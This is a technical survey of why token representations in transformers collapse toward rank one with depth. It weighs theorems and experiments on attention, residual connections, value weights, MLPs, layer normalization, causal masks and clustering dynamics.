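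*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* reports results for small vision transformers trained from scratch without residual connections. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, accuracy rose from 55% with one layer to 64% with two, then fell to 57% with four, 49% with eight and 10% with twelve, which is no better than guessing. So training from scratch does not make deep networks without residual connections usable. The paper also tested a variant that carries part of the attention scores over from layer to layer, for which it proves a bound without the doubly exponential decay. That variant reached 80% with eight layers but also fell to 10% with twelve, so rank collapse may not be the only cause, and general difficulties in training deep networks probably contributed.

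*Force without transmission* (2026) provides further evidence for the feedback between tokens and attention. Weakening the residual connections during training made networks of 12 and 24 layers collapse. Attention in the collapsed networks was nearly uniform, with a normalized entropy of 0.94 to 0.99, against 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy networks. This fits the theory, which predicts only that the attention rows agree with one another, as nearly uniform rows do. In all eight cases of the main study, the rank had not recovered after 4,000 further training steps.

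### Short and long paths

With residual connections, a path can also skip layers, so its length can range from 0 to L. A network with six layers of two heads each has 729 paths. Of these, 12 pass through exactly one head and 496 pass through four or more. If each head on a path makes tokens more alike, the few short paths should carry most of the useful information.

Dong and colleagues tested this on three tasks, with a separate six-layer model for each. The first model memorized random binary labels for the tokens of 500 English sentences. The second sorted eight letters drawn from an alphabet of ten. The third identified which of ten points in the plane lie on their convex hull, the boundary of the smallest convex shape that contains them all. After normal training, the researchers picked random paths of a given length, summed the outputs of only those paths, normalized the sum and measured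 the accuracy.

Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorization, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on the convex hull. Accuracy fell as paths grew longer, and the longest did little better than guessing. Paths of length zero, which pass through no head, contained no useful information about the tasks, probably because solving them requires comparing tokens. Dong and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks.

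The result is consistent with the theorem but does not show that rank collapse is the cause. Training adjusts the sum of all paths, so a long path may contribute a small correction that is useful only when added to the other paths. The models were also small, with widths of 48 to 250 and two or three heads per layer.

### Attention as a low-pass filter

Wang and colleagues derive a related theorem using ideas from signal processing. They split each column of X into its average over all tokens, which they treat as the zero-frequency part, and the remainder, which they treat as the high-frequency part. They call an operation a low-pass filter if repeating it makes the high-frequency part vanish relative to the average.

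They prove that every softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter, however the layer computes its scores. The rows of such a matrix sum to one, and without a causal mask its entries are all positive. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result on positive matrices, then implies that only the constant signal has eigenvalue 1 and that every other eigenvalue is smaller in absolute value. Repeated multiplication by the matrix therefore removes everything except the constant signal.

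This theorem sets no limit on the size of the weights or inputs, whereas the bound of Dong and colleagues requires both to be small. But it applies the same matrix repeatedly and leaves out W, so it omits the feedback in which similar tokens produce similar attention. The decay is only exponential and can be extremely slow. For the tokens (1, 3) and (1, −3), the second eigenvalue of the attention matrix is about 0.99999997, so the difference would take more than 20 million repetitions of that matrix to halve. The theorem also identifies the limit, a matrix of identical tokens. Wang and colleagues present this as an advance, but it is less of a difference than it seems because Dong and colleagues already measure the distance to a matrix with identical rows.

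Real networks use a different attention matrix in each layer. Wang and colleagues extend the result to such networks by proving that a product of attention matrices is also a low-pass filter. But their proof covers a finite product, which makes the tokens converge only if the whole product is applied repeatedly. It does not show that an endless sequence of different matrices must make all tokens equal. For example, if two tokens give each other a weight of 1/4 in the first layer, 1/16 in the second, 1/64 in the third and so on, each matrix is a low-pass filter, but the gap between the tokens never falls below 41% of its original size. The theorem of Wu and colleagues on graph attention excludes this case because it assumes that every weight stays above a fixed minimum.

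Wang and colleagues also bound the rate of smoothing in one layer. If the largest score has absolute value α, the size of the high-frequency part grows by at most a factor of

‖W_V‖ √(n e²ᵅ / (e²ᵅ + n − 1))

where ‖W_V‖ is the most by which the value matrix can stretch a vector. The square root is never below 1, even for uniform attention, which makes all tokens equal in one step. The formula can therefore guarantee decay only if the value matrix shrinks vectors. For 128 tokens and α = 1, it would have to shrink them to less than 38% of their length. Such a matrix also shrinks what the tokens have in common, so this bound does not separate tokens becoming alike from tokens becoming small.

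Dovonon and colleagues avoid the confusion by including W and looking at proportions. If A and W are the same in every layer and there is no residual connection, each eigenvalue of the update is the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of W. The largest product always includes A's eigenvalue of 1, so the constant signal eventually dominates, however large the weights are.

Wang and colleagues removed the residual connections from a trained 12-layer vision transformer and found that the high-frequency part decayed exponentially with depth, as their theory predicts. They did not retrain the model, so the warning about shifted inputs applies here too.

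### Attention balanced in both directions

Softmax makes each row of the attention matrix sum to one, but the column sums can differ, so some tokens receive far more attention than others. The Sinkhorn algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns until both sum to one. In the resulting doubly stochastic matrix, every token receives as much total attention as it gives. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, asked whether making attention doubly stochastic slows rank collapse.

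In theory, Sinkhorn attention changes little. The bound derived for networks of attention alone has the same form, with the initial deviation again raised to the power 3ᴸ. This is because, as before, attention with small scores equals uniform averaging plus a correction proportional to the scores, and the part of the scores that matters contains two deviations. The proof holds only for scores close to zero. It uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and replaces c by λβH/√(nm), where λ is at most 1.

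In trained networks, however, Sinkhorn attention preserved rank better. Lapenna and colleagues trained complete transformers from scratch on news articles and two sets of images, once with each kind of attention. They then sampled 100 paths at each length, multiplied the attention matrices along each path, and measured how far the product was from its best rank-one approximation. Averaged over the first eight layers, the product was further from rank one with Sinkhorn attention on 98.6% of paths for the news articles, 78.8% for photographs of cats and dogs, and 65.5% for handwritten digits.

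The advantage was smaller in the token vectors themselves. With residual connections, Sinkhorn attention clearly preserved their rank better only on the news articles. Without residual connections, rank was too low from the first layers to compare. The advantage also disappeared when Lapenna and colleagues multiplied random matrices instead of trained ones, which suggests that it depends on how the trained attention matrices of different layers fit together. Neither bound describes that relationship, and because both are upper limits, they cannot show which kind of attention collapses more slowly in practice.

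### From attention alone to a working transformer

These results show that depth helps little in a network that only mixes tokens. A few layers can permanently erase the differences between tokens unless the weights or inputs are large enough to keep attention concentrated. In a working transformer, something else must preserve those differences, and the experiments suggest it is mainly the residual connections.

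The layers of a working transformer compute X + A X W instead of A X W, so the theorems do not show that it collapses. The same cubic estimate implies that when tokens are already similar, attention returns nearly the same vector for all of them. Adding that vector to each token leaves their differences almost unchanged. In the two-token example, one layer with a residual connection turns (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) into (2, 0.622) and (2, −0.622), so the gap grows slightly instead of falling by three quarters.

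But the shared coordinate has doubled, so the gap is smaller relative to the length of the vectors. A W that reverses signs would have removed the shared coordinate instead. Whether tokens grow more alike in a transformer therefore depends on the value weights as well as the attention matrix.

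## Residual connections, value weights and MLP layers

With residual connections, the part that all token representations share and the differences between them can both grow. The representations become more alike if the shared part grows faster. Dovonon and colleagues showed that in a network that repeats one attention layer, the outcome depends on the eigenvalues of both the attention matrix and the value-output weights.

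### A growth factor for each pattern

The update is X′ = X + A X W. Take a column u, with one entry per token, that A only rescales, so that A u = a u. Take also a row w, with one entry per coordinate, that W only rescales, so that w W = h w. In the pattern u w, token i holds the vector uᵢ w. One layer turns this pattern into

u w + (A u)(w W) = (1 + h a) u w

Each layer multiplies the pattern by 1 + ha without changing its shape. If A and W each have a full set of eigenvectors, any set of token vectors is a sum of such patterns, and L layers multiply each pattern by its own (1 + ha)ᴸ. The pattern with the largest |1 + ha| eventually outweighs the rest.

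The signal that all tokens share has the largest eigenvalue of A, a = 1. Without the residual connection, the factor is ha, so this signal always dominates. The residual connection changes the factor to 1 + ha. When h is negative, a larger a can make this factor smaller, so the shared signal may not dominate.

Dovonon and colleagues also state that the eigenvalues of A are all real. Some positive matrices have complex eigenvalues, but the comparison of |1 + ha| works for those too. Under a causal mask, the eigenvalues are the tokens' attention weights on themselves, so they lie between 0 and 1.

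### Two tokens with a residual connection

Suppose two tokens start at (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each gives itself a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25, so A has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. If W multiplies every vector by h, each layer multiplies the first coordinate, which the tokens share, by 1 + h and the second, where they differ, by 1 + 0.5h.

| h | Factor for the shared part | Factor for the difference | First coordinate after 10 layers | Size of second coordinate after 10 layers | Cosine similarity after 10 layers |
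|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1,024 | 57.7 | 0.994 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.056 | −0.999 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

With h = 1, the difference between the tokens never shrinks, and after ten layers it is 57.7 times its original size. But the shared part is 1,024 times its original size, so the two vectors point in almost the same direction. A later layer could recover the difference by scaling down the first coordinate. With h = −0.5, both parts shrink, but the shared part shrinks faster and the tokens end up pointing in nearly opposite directions.

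A negative h preserves differences only if its magnitude is small enough. For a real eigenvalue a below 1, the difference grows relative to the shared part exactly when h lies between −2/(1 + a) and 0, which here means between −4/3 and 0. With h = −3, the update reverses and doubles the shared part while halving the difference.

### Convergence, rank collapse or neither

In general W has many eigenvalues, and Dovonon and colleagues classify the outcomes by which pattern has the largest factor. If a single pattern has the largest factor and its a = 1, the differences between token vectors shrink toward zero relative to the vectors' size. The cosine similarity between tokens then tends to 1, and the matrix of token vectors collapses to rank one.

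If a single pattern with another eigenvalue of A has the largest factor, only the rank collapses. All tokens end up on one line, at different positions and on both sides of zero, as in the example with h = −0.5.

Neither happens if several patterns tie for the largest factor and differ both in how they vary across tokens and in direction. A narrow attention head can produce exact ties of this kind. If a head of width 64 writes to a residual stream of width 768, at least 704 eigenvalues of W are zero. The factor for those directions is exactly 1 for any value of a, so the head leaves them unchanged. If every other factor is below 1 in absolute value, the tokens keep their differences in those directions indefinitely.

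When a lies between 0 and 1, the factor 1 + ha is a weighted average of 1 and 1 + h, so its absolute value cannot exceed the larger of 1 and |1 + h|. If all eigenvalues of A are positive, as they are under a causal mask, a single h with |1 + h| above 1 is enough to make the tokens converge, so they can avoid converging only if no pattern grows.

This condition is hard to meet. Dovonon and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of W in trained language models are distributed symmetrically around zero, so many are positive. A language model that repeated one of these layers forever would probably converge. Actual models have finite depth and use different weights and attention matrices in each layer, so the next layer may not amplify the same direction. With h = 0.05 and a = 0.5, the ratio of the difference to the shared part shrinks by only 2.4% per layer and is still 42% of its initial value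 after 36 layers.

Dovonon and colleagues used their theory to design two versions of a layer. In both, they learned the eigenvectors of W freely but restricted its eigenvalues. The range from −1 to 0 should preserve differences between tokens, and the range from 0 to 1 should smooth them. They then trained complete transformers, with normalization, MLPs and changing attention.

On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, both versions behaved as predicted on all three measures. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the restriction hardly changed the distance from the mean token or the cosine similarity, and changed effective rank somewhat in later layers. In a small BERT model, each version had the predicted effect on some measures and little effect on others, possibly because layer normalization has learned scales, and a negative scale can reverse the effect of h. So the eigenvalues of W influence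 smoothing but don't control it in a complete network.

### Untrained networks

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about residual connections. They studied untrained networks with random weights and assumed uniform attention, an assumption that becomes more accurate as query and key vectors gain dimensions. They also replaced the MLP's nonlinear function with a linear one.

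Uniform attention computes the mean token, and the layer adds the same transformed copy of it to every token, so the differences between tokens do not change. But the copy has passed through a random matrix, so it is on average perpendicular to the mean token, and adding it makes the mean token longer. If the layer scales the attention output by α before adding it, the expected squared length of the mean token grows by a factor of 1 + α² per layer. The linear MLP enlarges the mean token and the differences equally, so it does not change their relative size.

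With the usual α = 1, the shared part doubles in squared length at every layer. If it starts at 10% of the tokens' total squared length, it reaches 99.8% after 12 layers. Noci and colleagues proved that the correlation between tokens tends to 1 as such a network gets deeper. They propose making α proportional to 1/√L in a network with L layers. With α = 1/√L, the shared part's squared length grows over the whole network by a factor of (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which is always less than e, about 2.72. In the same example, the shared part ends at 22.5% of the total in a 12-layer network and 23.1% in a 100-layer network.

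The result is consistent with that of Dovonon and colleagues. Uniform attention has a = 0 for every difference, so the factor for differences is 1, and random weights make the shared part grow on average. Training can change both conditions if it can get started.

Another theorem by Noci and colleagues shows that the gradients of the query and key weights are zero when all tokens have the same vector. Changing these weights can change where a token attends, but the average it receives stays the same, so the error doesn't change. The value weights still receive a gradient, because they change the vector that every token gets.

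When tokens are similar but not identical, the gradients are merely small. For tokens drawn from a normal distribution with correlation ρ, Noci and colleagues calculated that the squared gradient of the attention output is proportional to (1 − ρ)² for the queries and to 1 + ρ(n − 1) for the values, where n is the number of tokens. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 in a text of 128 tokens cuts the query gradient to a tenth of its length and makes the value gradient almost eleven times as long, so one learning rate cannot suit both. Noci and colleagues suggest this is one reason transformers are usually trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

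To test this, Noci and colleagues trained 12-layer German-to-English translation models with plain gradient descent and scored them by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. A standard model scored 31.4. Removing normalization and scaling the residual branches raised the score to 32.8. Adding a factor inside the softmax to control the query and key gradients produced a larger gain, to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 of the standard model trained with Adam.

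Many large models do not scale their branches by depth. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, lists models from Meta, DeepSeek, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI that add branch outputs without scaling them down. In these models, normalization keeps the size of each addition roughly constant while the residual stream grows, so later layers make smaller relative changes even without depth scaling.

### When the weights are small

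Alman and Song argue in *Only Large Weights (And Not Skip Connections)* that residual connections are not what gives deep attention networks their power. They consider networks of attention layers that have residual connections and whose query, key and value weights are all at most η in size. They prove that these networks undergo "layer collapse", meaning that a single-layer network can reproduce the output of any of them with an error of at most a constant times η times the largest entry of the input.

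The proof removes layers one at a time. Attention with small weights returns nearly the same vector for every token, and this output hardly affects what later layers compute, so deleting the layer causes only a small error.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because small value weights limit how much a layer can change the residual stream. If each of 12 layers changes the stream by at most 1%, together they change it by at most 12.7%. A single layer with zero value weights, which returns its input unchanged, therefore already achieves an error of the same order in η.

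When the weights are small, every h is close to zero, so every growth factor 1 + ha is close to 1. The tokens stay distinct, but the layers do almost nothing. Alman and Song are right that keeping tokens distinct is not enough to make a deep network useful, but their result does not show that residual connections fail to keep them distinct.

### The residual theorem about exact rank

A theorem in Cirrincione's *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) supports residual connections. For fixed weights and almost every input X whose rank is below the maximum, the layer's output X + attention(X) has strictly higher exact rank than X, even without an MLP.

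The proof uses the fact that a matrix has rank at most r only if certain determinants computed from its entries are all zero. Softmax attention is smooth enough that these equations hold either for every input or only for a negligible set of inputs, so one input where they fail is enough to show that they fail for almost all inputs. Cirrincione's counterexample is a text in which only one token has a nonzero vector. W turns this vector in a new direction, attention copies the result to the other tokens, and the rank rises from one to two.

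Cirrincione measures the exceptions to "almost every" against all possible matrices, but matrices with less than full rank are themselves a negligible part of that set. The theorem as stated would therefore be true whatever attention did to them. A sound version would compare only matrices of the same rank, and the counterexample suggests that such a version holds. An input whose tokens are all identical would still be an important exception, because attention gives every token the same output and the rank stays at one.

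Even a repaired theorem would guarantee little, because exact rank also counts directions that contribute almost nothing. In the two-token example with h = 1, the exact rank is 2 at every depth, but after ten layers the stable rank has fallen to 1.003 and the effective rank to 1.23. Everett draws the same distinction for MLP networks, where residual connections prevent the loss of exact rank if the branches are small, but effective rank still falls from block to block.

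### Weakening the residual connections during training

The experiments in *Force without transmission* provide more direct evidence. Hofmann and Mäder trained small language models with 9 or 11 million parameters and multiplied the residual stream by a factor α before each addition. They kept α at 1 for 1,500 steps and then lowered it to 0.02 over the next 1,500. The models collapsed when α reached 0.02 to 0.03. Their prediction error was then almost as high as that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

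With this change, the growth factor for a pattern becomes α + ha instead of 1 + ha. Suppose h = 1 and attention is uniform, so that a is 0. In each layer, an intact residual connection then halves the difference relative to the shared part, while one with α = 0.02 reduces it to about a fiftieth.

Hofmann and Mäder tried to repair the collapsed models, keeping α at 0.02, by adding terms to the training loss that reward higher rank or lower cosine similarity between tokens. None of the terms restored the rank in any of eight models, and a replication with new models gave the same result. The terms did not fail simply because they were too weak, because one term's gradient was about 9% as large as the main training loss's gradient, and strengthening that term did not help.

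The reason appears to be that almost no gradient reached the weights that had to change. In 17 of 18 collapsed models, the main loss gave the query and key weights of every layer a gradient below one millionth, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy models. Noci and colleagues had derived this effect for untrained networks, and these measurements confirm it in trained ones. The added term produced a substantial gradient near the input, where the tokens still differed somewhat. It raised the rank in the first layer to 8 or 9, but by the middle layer the rank had fallen back to between 1.6 and 2.7.

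Gradually raising α back to 1 restored the rank in all 18 models. When Hofmann and Mäder reset α to 1 in one step, the query and key gradients grew about ten-million-fold or more in every layer before training had changed any weights. The models then learned to distinguish tokens again.

When α was raised gradually, the models recovered only at values above the one at which they had collapsed. Those with 12 layers regained their rank at values between 0.25 and 1, and those with 24 layers only at 1. Resetting α immediately worked at lower values: seven of eight models recovered at 0.3 and all eight at 0.6. Only two recovered at 0.1, although all eight had still been healthy at that value while α was being lowered. The growth factors suggest why. A healthy model has concentrated attention, so a may be around 0.9, and with h = 1 and α = 0.1 a layer preserves 91% of the relative difference. In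 a collapsed model a is close to 0, and a layer with the same α preserves only 9%. A residual connection that keeps tokens distinct in a healthy model can therefore be too weak to restore their differences after a collapse.

Waiting also made recovery harder. When Hofmann and Mäder left 24-layer models collapsed for at least 500 more steps before raising α to 0.3, none recovered. Every model that did regain its rank after the residual connection was restored still predicted text worse than its healthy counterpart at the end of the experiment, perhaps partly because it had lost training time.

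Collapse can also occur with intact residual connections. Multiplying the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps lowered the rank of eight new models below the collapse threshold. Their query and key weights still received usable gradients, and all eight regained their rank without intervention. With a factor of 32, none had recovered by the end of the experiment, although their rank was rising. These are very small models trained on a single dataset, so the thresholds may not apply to larger ones.

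Transformers can keep tokens distinct enough for training without residual connections. According to *Cutting the Skip* (2025), He and colleagues trained such transformers in 2023 by modifying attention so that the matrix of similarities between tokens did not approach rank one.

### What MLP layers can and cannot restore

*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) points out that an MLP can change how token vectors lie relative to one another, even though it processes each token separately. Suppose three tokens are represented by the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which form a matrix of rank one. An MLP with the three hidden units ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) turns them into (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). These vectors are linearly independent, so the rank is now three. A linear map cannot raise the rank.

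*RankFormer* (2026), a paper on transformers for time series, proves more generally that an MLP with suitable weights can give its output the highest possible rank, which is the smaller of the number of tokens and the number of coordinates. But the weights in the proof depend on the given tokens, whereas a trained MLP has to use the same weights for every text.

An MLP also can't separate identical tokens, since it returns equal outputs for equal inputs, and it has difficulty with nearly equal ones. To spread apart the numbers 1, 1.001 and 1.002, it would need hidden units with thresholds a thousandth apart, and the next matrix would have to magnify the results about a thousandfold. This is one reason to expect MLPs to be a poor substitute for residual connections, and Dong and colleagues did find that the models they tested collapsed without residual connections even when the MLPs remained.

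Cirrincione concludes that MLPs are sufficient but not necessary to prevent rank collapse, and that transformers need them instead to create directions outside the span of the original token vectors, which he says attention cannot do. His own counterexample contradicts this claim about attention, because its value weights create such a direction. A more defensible distinction is that W applies the same linear map to every token, while an MLP can treat tokens differently depending on which side of a threshold they fall.

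Everett's study of networks of MLP blocks without attention, mostly before training, shows that MLPs can also reduce rank. It measures the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input affect the output. If this rank is low, most small changes have almost no effect. In a plain stack of MLPs, the rank falls with every block. ReLU contributes to this drop because it sets about half of the hidden units to zero, and those units pass on no changes.

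The residual connection restores the rank because it passes every change on directly. Everett shows this in networks with a residual connection only around every fourth block, where the effective rank falls through the blocks and jumps back up at each connection.

The wide hidden layer is one of two features of a standard MLP that limit the damage. If half the hidden units are inactive, the hidden layer must be at least twice as wide as the residual stream for the remaining units to cover every direction. At exactly twice the width, some directions are barely preserved, so the usual factor of four leaves a useful margin.

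The other is the second matrix, which projects the hidden units back into the stream. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average over many inputs is positive in every coordinate. If the blocks added these outputs to the stream directly, each would push all vectors in the same direction, and this common part would grow in proportion to depth. The second matrix maps each block's average to a different random direction, so the averages partly cancel.

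In Everett's 512-block networks without a second matrix, a single common direction accounted for nearly all of the vectors' squared length. With the second matrix, it accounted for 70%, and the effective rank stayed near half the width. Everett distinguishes these results from token collapse because the vectors come from independent inputs rather than from one text. But an MLP processes each vector separately, so the same common direction could also build up across the tokens of a text.

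Low rank did not always harm training. Everett trained networks of both designs on CIFAR-10, with normalization and up to 1,000 blocks. The two designs' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, even though the design without a second matrix started with an effective rank of about two. But networks whose Jacobian had collapsed fell towards chance accuracy. So training seems to depend more on whether changes in the input still reach the output than on whether the vectors look alike at the start. But CIFAR-10 is an easy task, and Everett leaves open whether the same holds for harder ones.

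In trained language models, attention can raise rank and the MLP can lower it, the reverse of the simple picture in which attention lowers rank and MLPs restore it. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the effective rank of the residual stream before and after each part of a layer in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer it calls the bottleneck, attention raised effective rank by an average of 5% (95% interval 1% to 11%), and the MLP lowered it by 7% (2% to 13%). The directions were the same for both models on all three sets of questions. The averages are uncertain and describe only one layer in each network.

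Whether MLPs counteract oversmoothing also depends on the measure. MLPs lowered effective rank in 11 of the 13 models that Dovonon and colleagues examined, but they also increased the differences between tokens relative to the mean token in 11 of the 13. An MLP can do both by pushing tokens further apart along a few directions.

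## Normalization, masks and long-lived token clusters

Transformers normalize the vectors in the residual stream as well as adding to them. In a section titled "Layer normalization plays no role", Dong and colleagues argued that normalization does not mitigate rank collapse, because multiplying the token vectors by a matrix on the right cannot raise their rank. They wrote the rescaling as such a matrix, which merges with the layer's weights W.

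*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, published by Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues in 2024, presented a correction and a counterexample. Some of them had earlier proved the collapse theorem for graph attention networks.

### One rescaling and many

Layer normalization rescales each token separately, so its matrix multiplies the token matrix on the left and cannot be merged with W. The conclusion about exact rank still holds after this correction, because multiplying each row by a nonzero number does not change the rank. The rescaling also preserves the angles between tokens, but it affects the next layer's average because it restores a shortened token to full length before attention mixes it again.

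The counterexample has two tokens, a causal mask, and no residual connections or MLPs. The mask makes the first token attend only to itself. The query and key weights are zero, so the second token attends equally to both. The layer then applies a matrix W that turns (a, b) into (a, b + wa) and rescales each token to length 1. With w = 2, a first token at (0, 1) stays there, and a second token that starts at (−1, 0) moves as follows.

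| Layers | Second token with normalization | Second token without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−0.50, −0.50) |
| 2 | (−0.53, −0.85) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| 3 | (−0.50, −0.86) | (−0.13, 0.13) |
| 10 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (−0.001, 0.98) |
| Limit | (−0.50, −0.87) | (0, 1) |

When the second token is at (−0.50, −0.87), averaging it with the first token gives (−0.25, 0.07), and W maps this to (−0.25, −0.43). The result has the second token's original direction but half its length, so normalization returns it to (−0.50, −0.87), and the two tokens stay 150° apart in every later layer. Without normalization, the second token would enter the next average at half its length, and the first token would outweigh it. With normalization, about 42% of starting directions for the second token lead to the 150° separation, and the others lead to collapse.

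Wu and colleagues extend the example to any number of tokens. They prove that for suitable weights, a set of inputs with positive probability never converges to rank one. In the proof, they take the tokens in order, assuming that the earlier ones have already settled. In simulations, only small regions of starting positions led to the higher-rank arrangements.

They also prove that normalized attention still collapses exponentially if every value matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects vectors. Under a causal mask, the proof requires that no two tokens start more than 90° apart. So normalization can prevent complete collapse, but only with the right value weights. Dong and colleagues were right about the rank after one rescaling, but that does not determine what happens over many layers.

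Wu and colleagues tested the effect in a larger network by running 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens through stripped-down versions of BERT. With random weights and attention alone, the distance from the mean token fell to zero, and adding normalization kept it well above zero. They did not divide this distance by the size of the vectors, so part of the difference may arise because normalization stops the vectors from shrinking. With trained weights, normalization helped when combined with the other components. Residual connections without normalization made the distance unstable in deeper layers.

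### What masks change

Under a causal mask, every token receives something from the first. Wu and colleagues prove that one such common source is enough for collapse in a network of attention alone, even if its influence has to pass through intermediate tokens. The theorem assumes bounded query and key weights and value matrices whose products stay bounded. After t layers, the distance from the mean token is at most a constant times

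(1 − εʳ)^(t/r)

where ε is a lower limit on the attention weight of every permitted connection, and r is the number of steps from the common source to the token farthest from it. Under a causal mask r is 1, so causal masking alone does not stop the collapse.

A causal mask removes the doubly exponential speed of the collapse. The proof by Dong and colleagues requires every token to attend to every other, so that the rows of the attention matrix become equal as the tokens become similar. With the mask, the first token puts all its weight on itself, while a nearly identical second token splits its weight evenly between the two. The gap between them then halves in each layer, however small it is, whereas full attention would cube it.

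Local masks slow the collapse further. If each of 128 tokens attends only to itself and its predecessor, information from the first token needs at least 127 layers to reach the last. If each attends equally to itself and its two neighbours, the slowest-shrinking pattern of differences between tokens takes about 3,400 layers to halve, whereas uniform attention over the whole text would remove it in one layer. A local mask mainly preserves differences between distant parts of a text, because neighbouring tokens still blend quickly.

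The bound is only an upper limit, so it cannot show that local masks slow the collapse, and for the three-token window it guarantees almost nothing. Wu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. In the attention-only versions of BERT, the distance from the mean fell exponentially under all four masks they tried, but more slowly under the more local ones. Sharper attention also slowed the early collapse, mostly when tokens could attend to the whole text.

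With a local mask, useful information also needs more layers to cross the text. In the gpt-oss models, every second layer uses full attention, which provides a direct route from the first token to later ones.

### Tokens as particles

In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) treat tokens as particles that move as depth increases. Each residual layer adds a change to a token's vector, which moves the particle one step. With many small steps, depth acts like continuous time. If normalization keeps every vector at length 1, the particles move on the surface of a sphere.

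Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, a survey of this work, gives the basic equation as

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ), with Aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₗ exp(β xᵢ·xₗ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i, t is depth, and the sum is the usual attention average. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so each token attends most to tokens whose vectors point in similar directions. The number β sets the strength of this preference (unrelated to the weight limit β in the theorem of Dong and colleagues). The projection Pᵢ(y) = y − (xᵢ·y) xᵢ removes the part of the average that lies along xᵢ, which would only change the vector's length. The rest turns the vector towards those of the tokens it attends to. The equation has one head and no MLP.

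In three or more dimensions, all tokens eventually converge to a single point for any β ≥ 0 and almost every starting arrangement. The proof uses an energy, the sum of exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs of tokens. The motion always increases this energy, which is highest when all tokens coincide. Tokens can also rest in other arrangements, such as two tokens at opposite poles, but these are unstable. Almost any small disturbance moves the tokens away, so only exceptional starting arrangements lead to them.

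If all tokens start within one hemisphere, they converge exponentially. Random tokens almost surely meet this condition when their vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are tokens.

### Clusters that last

The theorem concerns infinite depth, and convergence can be extremely slow. If there are only two tokens and they start perpendicular, each initially gives the other an attention weight of 1/(1 + e^β), which is 0.27 for β = 1 and 0.0001 for β = 9. Solving the equation shows that they reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 after about 1.9 units of time for β = 1, 8.4 for β = 4 and 460 for β = 9. If one layer counts as one unit, 36 layers would bring the tokens together in the first two cases and leave them almost perpendicular in the third.

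When there are many tokens, those that start close together quickly merge into clusters that then hardly move. Mathematicians call this state metastable because it lasts a long time but not forever. Rigollet describes a theorem for tokens that start in well-separated groups. Each group contracts within a time proportional to β, and the groups then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β. Afterwards they merge one pair at a time, and when β is very large the closest pair merges first. The energy stays nearly level between mergers and jumps at each one. Calculations for simple cases suggest that the number of clusters grows roughly as the square root of β.

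A network of finite depth may therefore stop while it still has several clusters. Rigollet considers this desirable because a network can express more when its tokens form several clusters than when they have all merged. The differences between clusters survive, but those within each cluster keep shrinking. The theory also does not show that the clusters match the distinctions a task needs. With identity matrices, the clusters depend only on which vectors started close together, whereas a trained network can learn which tokens to bring together.

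### How fast tokens converge

To calculate the speed of the final merger, Rigollet assumes that every pair of tokens starts with the same nonnegative cosine similarity ρ. By symmetry, the similarities then stay equal to one another as they change. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space roughly satisfy this assumption, with ρ close to zero. The calculation also assumes identity matrices and no mask. The rates hold only once ρ is close to 1.

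The rate at which 1 − ρ shrinks depends on where the network normalizes. The original transformer used post-layer normalization, which normalizes the stream after adding each layer's output. With this method, 1 − ρ shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). GPT and Llama models use pre-layer normalization, which normalizes only the vectors that enter attention and lets the stream grow, and 1 − ρ then shrinks in proportion to 1/t². Between t = 10 and t = 20, it falls by a factor of about 485 million with post-layer normalization and by a factor of four with pre-layer normalization.

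The growing stream explains the difference. When the tokens are nearly aligned, each unit of depth adds about one unit of length in their common direction, so the stream's length is roughly t. An addition of fixed size turns a longer vector by a smaller angle, so the tokens approach each other at a rate proportional to 1/t:

d(1 − ρ)/dt ≈ −2(1 − ρ)/t

The solution is proportional to 1/t². Rigollet takes this as confirmation that pre-layer normalization makes better use of depth. But if later layers barely change the tokens' directions, they may contribute little to the computation.

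### Causal clusters

Under a causal mask, the first token moves independently of the others, and it stays fixed if the value matrix is the identity. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proves that in this case all later tokens converge to the first token's position from almost every starting configuration. The theorem allows any fixed query and key matrices, whereas the unmasked theorem in Rigollet's survey sets both to the identity.

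Karagodin and colleagues rarely observed this final state in simulations. In one run with 200 tokens on a circle and β = 64, seven clusters had formed by t = 150 and had barely moved by t = 500. Tokens that start far from every earlier token tend to become cluster centres because the earlier tokens attract them only weakly.

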